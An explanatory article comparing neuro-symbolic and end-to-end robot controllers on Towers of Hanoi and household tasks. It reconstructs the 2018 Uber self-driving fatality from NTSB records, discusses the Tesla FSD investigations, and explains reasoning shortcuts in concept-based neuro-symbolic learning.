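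The solver also doesn't give its predicates meaningful names, so people have to work out what they mean. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) describes an earlier version of the technique and the rule it found for moving a disk. The rule is correct, but it uses a predicate that is true when one disk is *not* on another, and some of its preconditions are redundant. In a later version, described in *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021), a single predicate, p, covers both "on" and "clear" (nothing is on top). A person can decode either rule in a few minutes, but a learned rule for a whole kitchen might take much longer.

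The planning robot first uses a standard planner to find a sequence of moves. An object detector estimates where each block is. Small diffusion networks, which work like the action expert of a VLA, then carry out each move in stages such as reaching and grasping. Each network receives only the positions of the objects that matter for its move, measured from the gripper.

The VLA was π0, an open model that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 episodes, half of which were complete three-block solutions and half of which began from random legal arrangements. One version received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" throughout. A second, planner-guided version received commands such as "Pick the blue block" from an optimal plan, each sent only after the simulator confirmed that the robot had completed the previous one.

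### Success rates and energy

| | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA | Neuro-symbolic robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three blocks, solved | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Three blocks, average progress | 49.6% | 23.9% | 97.3% |
| Four blocks, solved | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Four blocks, average progress | 2.5% | 3.6% | 84.4% |

The neuro-symbolic robot won by a wide margin, even though the VLA had practised the three-block puzzle. Four blocks were new to both.

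The VLA's lack of explicit rules was probably not the main reason it failed on three blocks. The shortest solution takes seven moves. A robot that always chose the right move but completed each one only 87% of the time would solve the puzzle in about $0.87^7 = 38\%$ of attempts, if failures were independent. The same calculation for the neuro-symbolic robot gives $0.99^7 = 93\%$. Both figures are close to the actual results. This is only a rough check, because the VLA's failures weren't independent: many attempts ended early, and most of the others went on to finish. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute the VLA's failures mainly to inaccurate movements rather than to moves in the wrong order. The explicit rules may still have helped the neuro-symbolic robot indirectly, because they determine which objects each diffusion network receives.

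Four blocks need 15 moves, and $0.87^{15}$ is about 12%, so inaccurate movement alone doesn't explain a score of zero. Both VLAs seemed to be repeating the three-block solution. They carried the top block towards the right platform, when it should have gone to the middle one.

The planner-guided VLA did this despite receiving the correct command. It also failed every three-block attempt with a valid plan made up of commands from its training data. The researchers had not expected this. They suggest, but did not test, that the variety of situations behind each command made the model less precise, whereas the end-to-end version had partly memorised the full solution.

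The researchers also asked three vision-language models to write plans from pictures and a description of the rules. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan 84% of the time and an invalid one the other 16%, while the other two models, both much smaller, never produced a valid plan. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its error rate is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Fine-tuning each VLA took more than a day and a half and used 65 to 69 megajoules, or about 18 to 19 kilowatt-hours. Training the neuro-symbolic robot took 34 minutes and used 0.85 megajoules, about one-eightieth as much energy. In the three-block games, the neuro-symbolic robot used about a tenth as much energy per attempt as the end-to-end VLA. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* presents the work as a proof of concept for AI systems that could use 100 times less energy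 than current ones. That is a big extrapolation from one puzzle and one VLA. The VLA figures leave out the energy used to pretrain π0. Including it would widen the gap, although the pretrained model can serve many other tasks.

### What the plan records

Duggan and colleagues did not measure interpretability or break down the neuro-symbolic robot's failures by part, so we have to infer from the two designs what an inspector could learn from a failed attempt.

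For three blocks, with block 1 the smallest and the stack starting on the left platform, the plan is:

| Move | Block | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | block 2 | right platform |
| 2 | 2 | block 3 | middle platform |
| 3 | 1 | right platform | block 2 |
| 4 | 3 | left platform | right platform |
| 5 | 1 | block 2 | left platform |
| 6 | 2 | middle platform | block 3 |
| 7 | 1 | left platform | block 2 |

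In readable predicates, which count a platform as larger than any block, move 2 looks like this:

- **Preconditions:** on(2, 3), clear(2), clear(middle), larger(middle, 2)
- **Becomes true:** on(2, middle), clear(3)
- **Becomes false:** on(2, 3), clear(middle)

These lines show that the robot moved block 1 first because clear(2) was false until it did. It couldn't put block 2 on the right platform because block 1 was there, or on block 1 because larger(1, 2) is false.

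But the robot plans only once, at the start, so the predicates describe what should be true after each move. If block 2 slips off the gripper and lands on the table, the plan still contains on(2, middle). An inspector needs the camera images or the detector's output to find out what happened.

### Finding the fault in a failed attempt

Suppose the robot reaches for block 1 at the start of move 3, but the gripper closes on nothing, three centimetres to the left of the block.

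With the neuro-symbolic robot, an inspector can start by using a short program to check whether the plan is valid under the robot's rules. If it isn't, the error is in the planner. If the plan is valid but puts a large block on a small one, the planner correctly applied a bad rule, and the inspector should look for a mistake in the graph that people helped to build.

If the plan is fine, the inspector next checks the detector's estimate of block 1's position. In simulation the true position is available, and on a real robot a person could measure it in the image. An estimate that is three centimetres too far left explains the miss. If the estimate was accurate, the controller is at fault. It may have steered badly or ended the reaching stage too early, since the robot also learns when each stage is complete. The inspector can confirm the diagnosis by giving the controller the true position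 and running the move again.

This works only if the robot stores the detector's estimates and the stage it was in, as well as the plan. Some failures have more than one cause. A one-centimetre error in the estimate and a one-centimetre error in the controller might each be harmless, but together they could make the robot miss the block.

Lorang and colleagues report that in their own experiments the robot failed only when a movement did not have its expected effect, never because of its reasoning. In those experiments, the robot received the objects' positions directly, with some added noise. The Tufts robot had to estimate them from images, so some of its failures may have come from the detector.

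When the end-to-end VLA misses the block in the same way, the recording consists of images, arm readings and motor commands. The inspector can see when the gripper closed and how far it was from the block, but cannot tell from the recording whether the network located the block wrongly, followed a path memorised from training, or located the block correctly and moved inaccurately. The network stores no explicit estimate of the block's position to compare with the actual position, although researchers can try to extract one from its activations.

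An inspector can still see from the VLA's behaviour where it tends to fail. Each move consists of a pick and a place, so the three-block puzzle has 14 sub-tasks. Many end-to-end attempts stopped after the fourth sub-task, and many planner-guided attempts failed at the third or fifth. The odd-numbered sub-tasks are picks, so both VLAs often got stuck when they had to pick up a block. An inspector can't tell from the sub-task count whether they missed the right block or reached for the wrong one. The count also relies on a detector in the simulator that has access to the position of every object.

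Changing the scene can narrow down the possible explanations further. If the inspector moves the block and the gripper returns to the same empty spot, the network is probably repeating a memorised path. The four-block test similarly showed that the VLAs kept using the three-block solution when it no longer applied. However, such tests take many attempts, and an accident on a real robot may not be repeatable.

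Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, show that engineers can assign faults to modules on real robots as well. In their system, a vision-language model identifies the objects and turns an instruction into a goal such as On(crackers, tray). Other pretrained networks estimate depth and suggest grasps, and a planner finds a sequence of actions and a path that avoids collisions. Over 173 trials the robot failed 55 times, and the researchers traced every failure to a module:

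| Source of the failure | Failures |
| --- | --- |
| Missed or unstable grasps | 31 |
| Wrong reconstruction of an object's shape | 13 |
| Vision-language model misidentified or misplaced an object | 6 |
| Planner found no plan in time | 5 |

An engineer can see that a better planner would help very little. But sorting the failures into categories involves some judgement. The robot looks at the scene only once, before it carries out the whole plan, so it can't retry when an object slips. Shen and colleagues count a slip as a grasping failure, but they call the lack of a second look the system's most important limitation. A better grasp would have prevented many of these failures, and a second attempt might have too.

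### Whether readable rules cost performance

On the Tufts puzzle, the more readable robot was also more accurate and needed fewer resources to train. This supports Rudin's view that people needn't give up performance to get a readable model, but the puzzle suits planning unusually well because it has a few rigid objects, all visible, and one kind of move with exact rules.

The advantage of planning may also have little to do with readability. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector-Quantized World Model*, built a robot that searches for a plan among unnamed states it learned from video. On a physical four-disk Towers of Hanoi, after training on full solutions, it averaged 99.6% progress through the puzzle, compared with 76% for a world-action model and 23% for π0.5, the successor to π0. After training on only short stretches of play, it averaged 100%, while the other two scored 5% or less.

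So a robot can benefit from search without readable predicates. Each of its learned states comes from a recorded camera frame, so an inspector could probably view a plan as a series of pictures. But the pictures would have no preconditions attached, so the inspector would have to guess why one could follow another.

On more varied tasks, the results depend on what the robot has to do. Shen and colleagues compared their planning system with the VLA π0.5, fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. The planning system succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and the VLA in 55. The planning system's lead was largest when the robot had to ignore clutter, interpret an instruction such as "the largest toy" or carry out several steps. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the VLA succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and the planning system in 22. In one simulated task, putting a banana in a bin, the VLA succeeded in nine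 of ten trials and the planning system in none. The planning system had approximated the banana with a shape that had no inward curves, which was a poor fit. The VLA was also better at moving red cubes to a plate (5 of 5, against 1 of 5), because it could try again after a bad grasp.

Results were similar on MolmoSpaces, a larger benchmark of simulated household tasks. Across nine picking and placing tasks, the planning system averaged 46.1%, higher than every end-to-end model that had not trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators. A VLA that had trained on such data averaged 60.1%. Shen and colleagues left out the benchmark's opening and closing tasks because their system can't do them.

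Other tasks are hard to describe in rules. A cup is either on the table or not, but a towel can crumple into endlessly many shapes, and it isn't obvious which predicates would be enough to plan a neat fold. *CF-VLA* (2026) reports tests in which real robots wiped a table, poured water and folded a towel into thirds. The new VLA succeeded 74.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.0% for π0.5. These results show that VLAs can do such jobs fairly well, but they don't show that planners can't, because no planning system was tested. Shen and colleagues added whiteboard wiping to their system in less than a day, with two new predicates, one new action and a purpose-built controller. They suggest using an end-to-end policy for folding.

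Readable rules can also take a lot of computing to learn. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, measure the "price of interpretability" as the extra computing and training time needed to obtain them. Their system, which classifies sequences of images and doesn't control a robot, starts with no rules. In each generation it creates many variants with different rules and trains a neural network for each one. It became highly accurate, but an ordinary end-to-end network reached similar accuracy with much less computing. The Tufts robot avoided most of this search because people had already labelled the moves and matched the arrangements, and the energy figures don't include their time.

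End-to-end policies are also improving quickly on tasks that need reasoning. *ARC*, an anonymous paper, fine-tuned π0.5 on existing demonstrations with added text explaining why each action was appropriate. The model's success rate on the paper's real-robot tasks rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. *ARC* did not test it on the Towers of Hanoi, but the result suggests that the 34% from an older VLA may not be a lasting limit.

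Shen and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, with a planner that calls end-to-end policies for skills such as folding or opening a drawer. Each skill would need stated preconditions and effects, so an inspector could check whether the robot chose it at the right moment. If the towel was still badly folded, the inspector would know which skill had failed, but not why.

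## Reconstructing a fatal crash from a self-driving car's records

Investigators cannot rerun a crash on a public road, so they have to rely on what the vehicle recorded. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

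The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the driving system more fully. Together, the reports give an unusually detailed account of how a hybrid system failed.

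### How the system predicted movement

Uber's system combined learned perception with rules that engineers had designed, although these were not logical rules like the Baxter's. It worked in stages:

1. Lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras detected an object.
2. The system labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
3. The label determined a goal. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the system assumed that it would stay where it was.
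4. The system combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict a path.
5. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its plan.

Two details of this design were especially important. When an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history and treated it as a new object. The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to rely on their observed speed and direction to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

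The system also had a rule for emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. This gave the system time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, though no alarm told the operator that the second had begun. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres.

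### The last six seconds

The NTSB built this timeline from Uber's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path of the pedestrian | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
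| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
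| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was going to turn right at the next intersection, not because of the pedestrian.

The woman was walking across the road throughout these six seconds, and the system kept detecting her. But each time it gave her a new label, it was left with a single position, which was not enough to work out her direction of travel. When it had no goal for her either, it assumed that she was standing still. The Baxter's program similarly assumes that a block stays where it is unless something shows that it has moved, which works well for blocks on a table.

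The lost history doesn't fully explain the wrong predictions. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the system could use its recent observations. It still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, even though she was walking towards the car's lane. The goal that came with the label seems to have outweighed her sideways movement. The NTSB notes that path prediction used many factors beyond those in its table, but doesn't explain how the system weighed them.

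### What the stages let investigators establish

Because the system worked in named stages, investigators could say where the prediction went wrong and which design decisions were responsible. The NTSB names three causes of the wrong prediction: the system failed to identify the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded tracking history when labels changed, and it could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking. The third is a clear example of a built-in assumption, but it probably mattered least here because, as the NTSB describes it, the crosswalk rule applied to objects already labelled as pedestrians, and the system never gave the woman that label.

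The records also allow a rough check of how much the one-second delay mattered. The logged speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

This was above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police estimated the car could achieve on that road. Brakes take time to build up force, so by then even full braking might not have stopped the car in time. If the system had started braking immediately but kept to its own limits, it would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. That might have affected her injuries, but the wrong predictions of the previous four seconds had already removed most of the chance to avoid the crash.

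Other findings came from outside the driving system's decision log. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a personal phone. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. The operator told investigators that they had been using the car's built-in tablet, which showed the route and let operators flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction at that time, and a streaming service's records showed that a television show had been playing on the operator's account for the whole trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

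Interviews and company documents then led investigators to the decisions behind the test programme:

- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between two sets of commands.
- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars.
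- Supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's.
- Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Volvo later simulated how its standard system would have responded, using 20 variations in how the woman might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, in a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

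### Why the label kept changing

Neither NTSB document explains why the system classified the same person as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within a few seconds. The final report attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. It also says at one point that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk, but neither document describes how a missing crosswalk could affect the label.

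Several factors could explain the labels. From the side, a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and the training data may have included few such examples. The woman wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact. However, darkness should matter less to lidar, which produced every label after the first. The investigators don't report testing any of these explanations.

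To test them, someone would need the classifier's score for every possible label at each moment, the lidar measurements behind those scores and the examples used in training. They could then rerun the recording without the bicycle, for example, and see whether the label stopped changing. The published timeline gives only the highest-scoring label at each moment. It traces the fault to the classifier, much as the broken cup's derivation leads back to glass(cup), but neither explains how the label was produced.

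Outsiders also have limited ability to verify the labels. Uber supplied the data summary and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators could compare the car's movements with Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed, but no second recorder captured the labels or predicted paths. Nothing suggests that Uber altered them, but investigators depended on Uber, whose system had failed, for both the data and an explanation of what the data meant.

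### Rules that Uber could have read beforehand

Uber's engineers could have read all of these rules at any time before the crash, because none was encoded in a neural network. They also had good reason to think about pedestrians in the road. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the system was driving. Uber's training course included jaywalking dummies, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

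Uber had considered some of the danger. It introduced the braking delay deliberately and relied on the operator to intervene during it. A reviewer could have learned from that rule what the car would do, but someone still had to decide whether a single operator was an adequate backup, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager to do so.

The loss of tracking history would have been easier to miss, because it does little harm as long as labels are stable. It becomes dangerous when the classifier keeps changing an object's label and a rule treats unknown objects as stationary. A fairly simple simulation could have exposed this by moving an object sideways across the road, changing its label every few tenths of a second, and showing the predicted path. Explicit rules made such a test possible, but someone still had to think of it, and the NTSB documents don't show whether Uber ever ran one.

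They also made repairs easier to specify. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing at up to 25 mph, the system kept an object's history when its label changed, could predict jaywalking, and no longer suppressed emergency braking. Volvo's safety systems stayed on, and each car had two operators again. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. But the new software also recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, and the NTSB said it included other changes. The simulation therefore can't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough without a better classifier.

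### What investigators can get from newer driving systems

The closest recent comparison is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise. Tesla has described recent versions as end-to-end. Documents from its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), don't describe the architecture and also cover older versions, so they are imperfect evidence about end-to-end driving.

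In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which cars allegedly ran red lights, entered oncoming lanes or used the wrong lane at an intersection. The summary describes what the cars did but not what inside the system caused it. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but the summary doesn't explain what was wrong or what Tesla changed.

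A second investigation, into crashes in glare, fog or dust, revealed more. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reports that Tesla's responses described additional crashes, and that in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So investigators can sometimes identify a failure of perception in these cars too. NHTSA does not publish the moment-by-moment data behind this finding.

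In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to provide a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Each timeline was to include how the system classified traffic lights and signs, whether it did so correctly, what manoeuvre it planned, what warnings it gave and what the driver did. These items are similar to those in the Tempe table, but the request doesn't prove that Tesla's software can supply every one.

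Even a complete timeline might be harder to interpret than Uber's. In the Uber system, the label fed directly into the rules that predicted a path. An end-to-end network could correctly output "red light" for the driver's display while the part that controls the car relied on something else. Investigators would need to know whether the displayed label had any influence on the driving, which a timeline alone can't tell them. (Some newer driving models also write out reasons for their actions, and the same doubt applies to those.)

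NHTSA's later request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for crash recorder data, logs from the car's internal network, video and drawings of the planned path. It also asks how Tesla trained the software that detects poor visibility, including how many examples showed fog, glare or dust, and requests ten random examples of each condition that triggers a warning. For a learned component, questions like these partly replace reading the rules. The answers could show that Tesla had trained the detector on very little fog, but not why it missed a particular fog bank.

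The public can see very little of what Tesla provided. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. In a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covering data on 22 incidents, Tesla argued that disclosure would reveal which data points its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. An outsider would need those facts to compare Tesla's records with Uber's.

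Even the regulator faces practical obstacles. Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week, according to a January memo from NHTSA (2026), and first had to convert logs and video into a readable format, according to a February memo from NHTSA (2026). Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, two US senators point out that Tesla's automated reporting receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication system.

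The public evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether an end-to-end car is harder to investigate than Uber's was. The NTSB published a timeline of the Uber car's internal decisions and NHTSA has published no such timeline, but confidentiality may explain that difference as much as software design does.

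## A driving system whose symbols do not mean what they say

Uber's software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which made the errors easy to recognise. But a network can also use a label consistently, and lead the car to the right decision every time, even though the label doesn't mean what its name suggests. These mismatches, called reasoning shortcuts, can arise when engineers train a perception network only on the decisions that follow from its outputs. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on this problem and illustrates it with the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

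### Learning concepts from decisions alone

A system that applies this rule has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that turns a dashcam image into probabilities for two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light". These concepts play the same role as the household robot's predicates. The inference layer applies the rule to them and outputs "stop" or "go". Engineers write the rule in advance, so training changes only the extractor.

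Labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, so engineers often train such systems on images labelled only with the correct decision. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the inference layer treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is

$$1 - (1 - 0.9)(1 - 0.2) = 0.92.$$

Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct decision more probable. But the probability of stopping would still be 0.92 if the extractor swapped its two numbers, so when an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, training does not favour the correct numbers over the swapped ones.

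Marconato and colleagues show that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited, error-free examples of every combination of pedestrians and lights. In an extreme case from Marra and colleagues, a network must read three handwritten digits and learns only from the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule on every example by reading every digit as 0.

### Counting the possible meanings

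With two true-or-false concepts, a scene can be in one of four states. The extractor might report each true state correctly or as one of the other three. The table shows how many of these reports would leave the decision unchanged. Its last two columns add a second task, in which the vehicle is an ambulance that, during an emergency, has to stop only for pedestrians. A switch signals to the system when there is an emergency.

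| True state | Normal decision | Reports that preserve it | Emergency decision | Reports that preserve both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | Go | 1 | Go | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | 3 | Go | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3 | Stop | 2 |
| Both | Stop | 3 | Stop | 2 |

For the normal rule alone, there are $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ ways to map true states to reported ones without changing any decision. One of these is the intended mapping and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, if $M_y$ different states lead to decision $y$, the number of such mappings is

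$$\prod_y M_y^{M_y}.$$

This number grows very quickly. If the car also had to stop for obstacles, seven of the eight possible states would lead to "stop", and there would be $7^7 = 823{,}543$ mappings. Correct decisions can't establish which one a network has learned. The count doesn't measure how likely each mapping is, and some may be much easier to learn than others.

Adding the emergency task leaves $1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$ mappings. In all four, the extractor reports pedestrians correctly. When a pedestrian is present, it can still be wrong about whether there is also a red light, because the vehicle stops either way. A third task that depended only on red lights, such as switching off the engine when the light is red, would leave only the intended mapping.

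The emergency task is so effective because the correct decision is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian, which means that recording the decision amounts to labelling pedestrians. A second task that depended on the same combination as the first, such as turning on the brake lights, would not remove any of the 27 mappings. Engineers also need examples of correct decisions for every task they add, and Marconato and colleagues note that it may not be obvious which tasks would remove all the shortcuts.

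### Right decisions with the wrong reason

Suppose the extractor has learned to report "red light only" whenever there is a pedestrian, a red light or both. When a pedestrian steps into an otherwise clear road, the car stops and the system gives a red light as the reason. This explanation is faithful, since the reported red light triggered the rule, but there is no red light. Comparing the explanation with the image would reveal the error, but checking only the decisions would not.

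If engineers then move this extractor to the ambulance and give it the emergency rule without further training, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Of the 27 mappings, 15 would make the ambulance go in at least one state where a pedestrian is present. Another eight would only make it stop unnecessarily at red lights, and the remaining four would work correctly.

A shortcut can also undermine a formal proof. An engineer might use a program to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, but if the proof relies on the extractor's own "pedestrian" concept, it covers only whatever that concept detects.

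The problem also affects agents that carry out longer tasks. Marconato and colleagues describe a simulated agent that must reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door while avoiding lava. The task is specified in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. The agent may swap the concepts "gem" and "pickaxe" without performing worse, because it needs both objects and can reach them in either order. The swap could cause failures if the agent reused these concepts for a task that involved only the gem.

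Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts are harmless if people need only accurate, rule-compliant decisions under conditions like those in training. But people often choose hybrids to read the symbols or reuse them under new rules, and shortcuts can make both unreliable.

### Results on driving images, digits and shapes

BDD-OIA is a dataset of about 22,500 dashcam frames. Each frame is labelled with the appropriate actions, such as moving forward or stopping, and the reasons for them. The reasons are drawn from 21 concepts, such as "person", "red light" and "road clear". Researchers can therefore train a system on the action labels alone and use the concept labels to test what it has learned.

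According to Marconato and colleagues, neuro-symbolic systems can choose actions on BDD-OIA with high accuracy while confusing pedestrians with red lights. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) measured how well DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, had learned the concepts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.08. Its concept collapse, which is higher when a network merges different concepts into one, was 0.82, where 0 means no merging.

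Shortcuts are probably not the only reason for the low F1 score. Some concepts appear in very few images, and some labels are wrong, such as those in a few frames labeled both "move forward" and "stop". In other frames, a cyclist who caused the car to stop has already moved away, so a system that processes one frame at a time can't identify the reason.

Simpler benchmarks give clearer evidence. In one, the system sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. It trains on 16 of the 100 possible pairs, which leaves 49 possible shortcuts, and is tested on other pairs. DeepProbLog identified 8% of the digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing. In another, it had to decide whether three pictures followed a common pattern of shapes or colours, and identified 39% of the shapes and colours correctly. Both benchmarks were designed to encourage shortcuts, so they show how bad the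 problem can get but don't measure how often it occurs in working robots.

### Concept labels and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to add concept labels, so that training also penalises the extractor for reporting a red light where people have marked a pedestrian. The main drawback is the amount of labelling required, since labelling all of BDD-OIA for 21 concepts takes more than 470,000 yes-or-no judgements.

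Even with concept labels, a sufficiently flexible network could be right on every combination of concepts that people have labelled and wrong on the rest, as Marconato and colleagues explain. Twenty-one true-or-false concepts have about two million combinations, although the traffic rules exclude some. Labelling a few concepts thoroughly may also achieve little. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled every 4 and 9 in the digit benchmark, DeepProbLog's concept F1 score was only 0.01. It reached 0.96 when they also rewarded the network for using a wider range of digits.

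Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's network converts each image into a list of numbers, $z$. For each concept $c$, it averages the lists for a few labelled examples to obtain a prototype, $\mu_c$. It then assigns a new image to a concept according to its distance from each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

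The sum covers the mutually exclusive concepts, such as the ten digits. During training, an unlabelled image therefore has to fit the rules and resemble the labelled examples of the concept the network assigns to it. This should make it harder for the network to classify a pedestrian as a red light if its representations of the two differ.

The researchers used one labelled image per concept for the digits and shapes, and 126 labelled images for BDD-OIA. As a comparison, they also used labelled images to pretrain an ordinary network, adding altered copies for the digits and shapes. The results for DeepProbLog were:

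| Benchmark and measure | No concept labels | Labels used for pretraining | Prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, concept F1 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Digits, collapse | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Shapes and colours, concept F1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Shapes and colours, collapse | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| BDD-OIA, collapse | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

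Prototypes nearly solved the digit problem. On shapes and colours, pretraining worked almost as well, so most of the gain there came from having labels. On the driving images, prototypes greatly reduced the merging of concepts and raised the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.16, which is still far too low for an inspector to rely on. The improvement in F1 is also uncertain, because the reported spreads (±0.13 without prototypes and ±0.15 with them) are about as large as the scores.

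In another test on BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave an ordinary network the same labelled images and a growing number of images without concept labels. Its concept predictions got worse as the number of unlabelled images grew, presumably because training for correct decisions outweighed the few concept labels. The prototype version's predictions deteriorated much less.

Prototypes work less well when some concepts have no labelled examples. On the shapes benchmark, leaving out the examples for one concept reduced the F1 score from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving them out for two reduced it to 0.42. The method also requires images of the same concept to end up close together, which is easier for triangles than for pedestrians in traffic.

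### Finding the ambiguity before or after training

Because the rules are explicit, engineers can look for shortcuts before training the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this with answer set programming, the method the Baxter robot uses to plan. The program searches for unintended mappings that satisfy all the rules. In one example, a network has to recognise the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are that the values it assigns to 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the values it assigns to 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both rules. Labelling one digit from each pair settles all four.

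The check can be slow for large sets of rules because ruling out every alternative mapping may take time that grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Finding one alternative is enough to prove that a shortcut is possible. Takemura and colleagues also show how to choose labels efficiently. In favourable cases, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible mappings, but in the worst case people have to label everything that is ambiguous. An engineer can't run this check on an end-to-end policy because the policy has no explicit rules to analyse.

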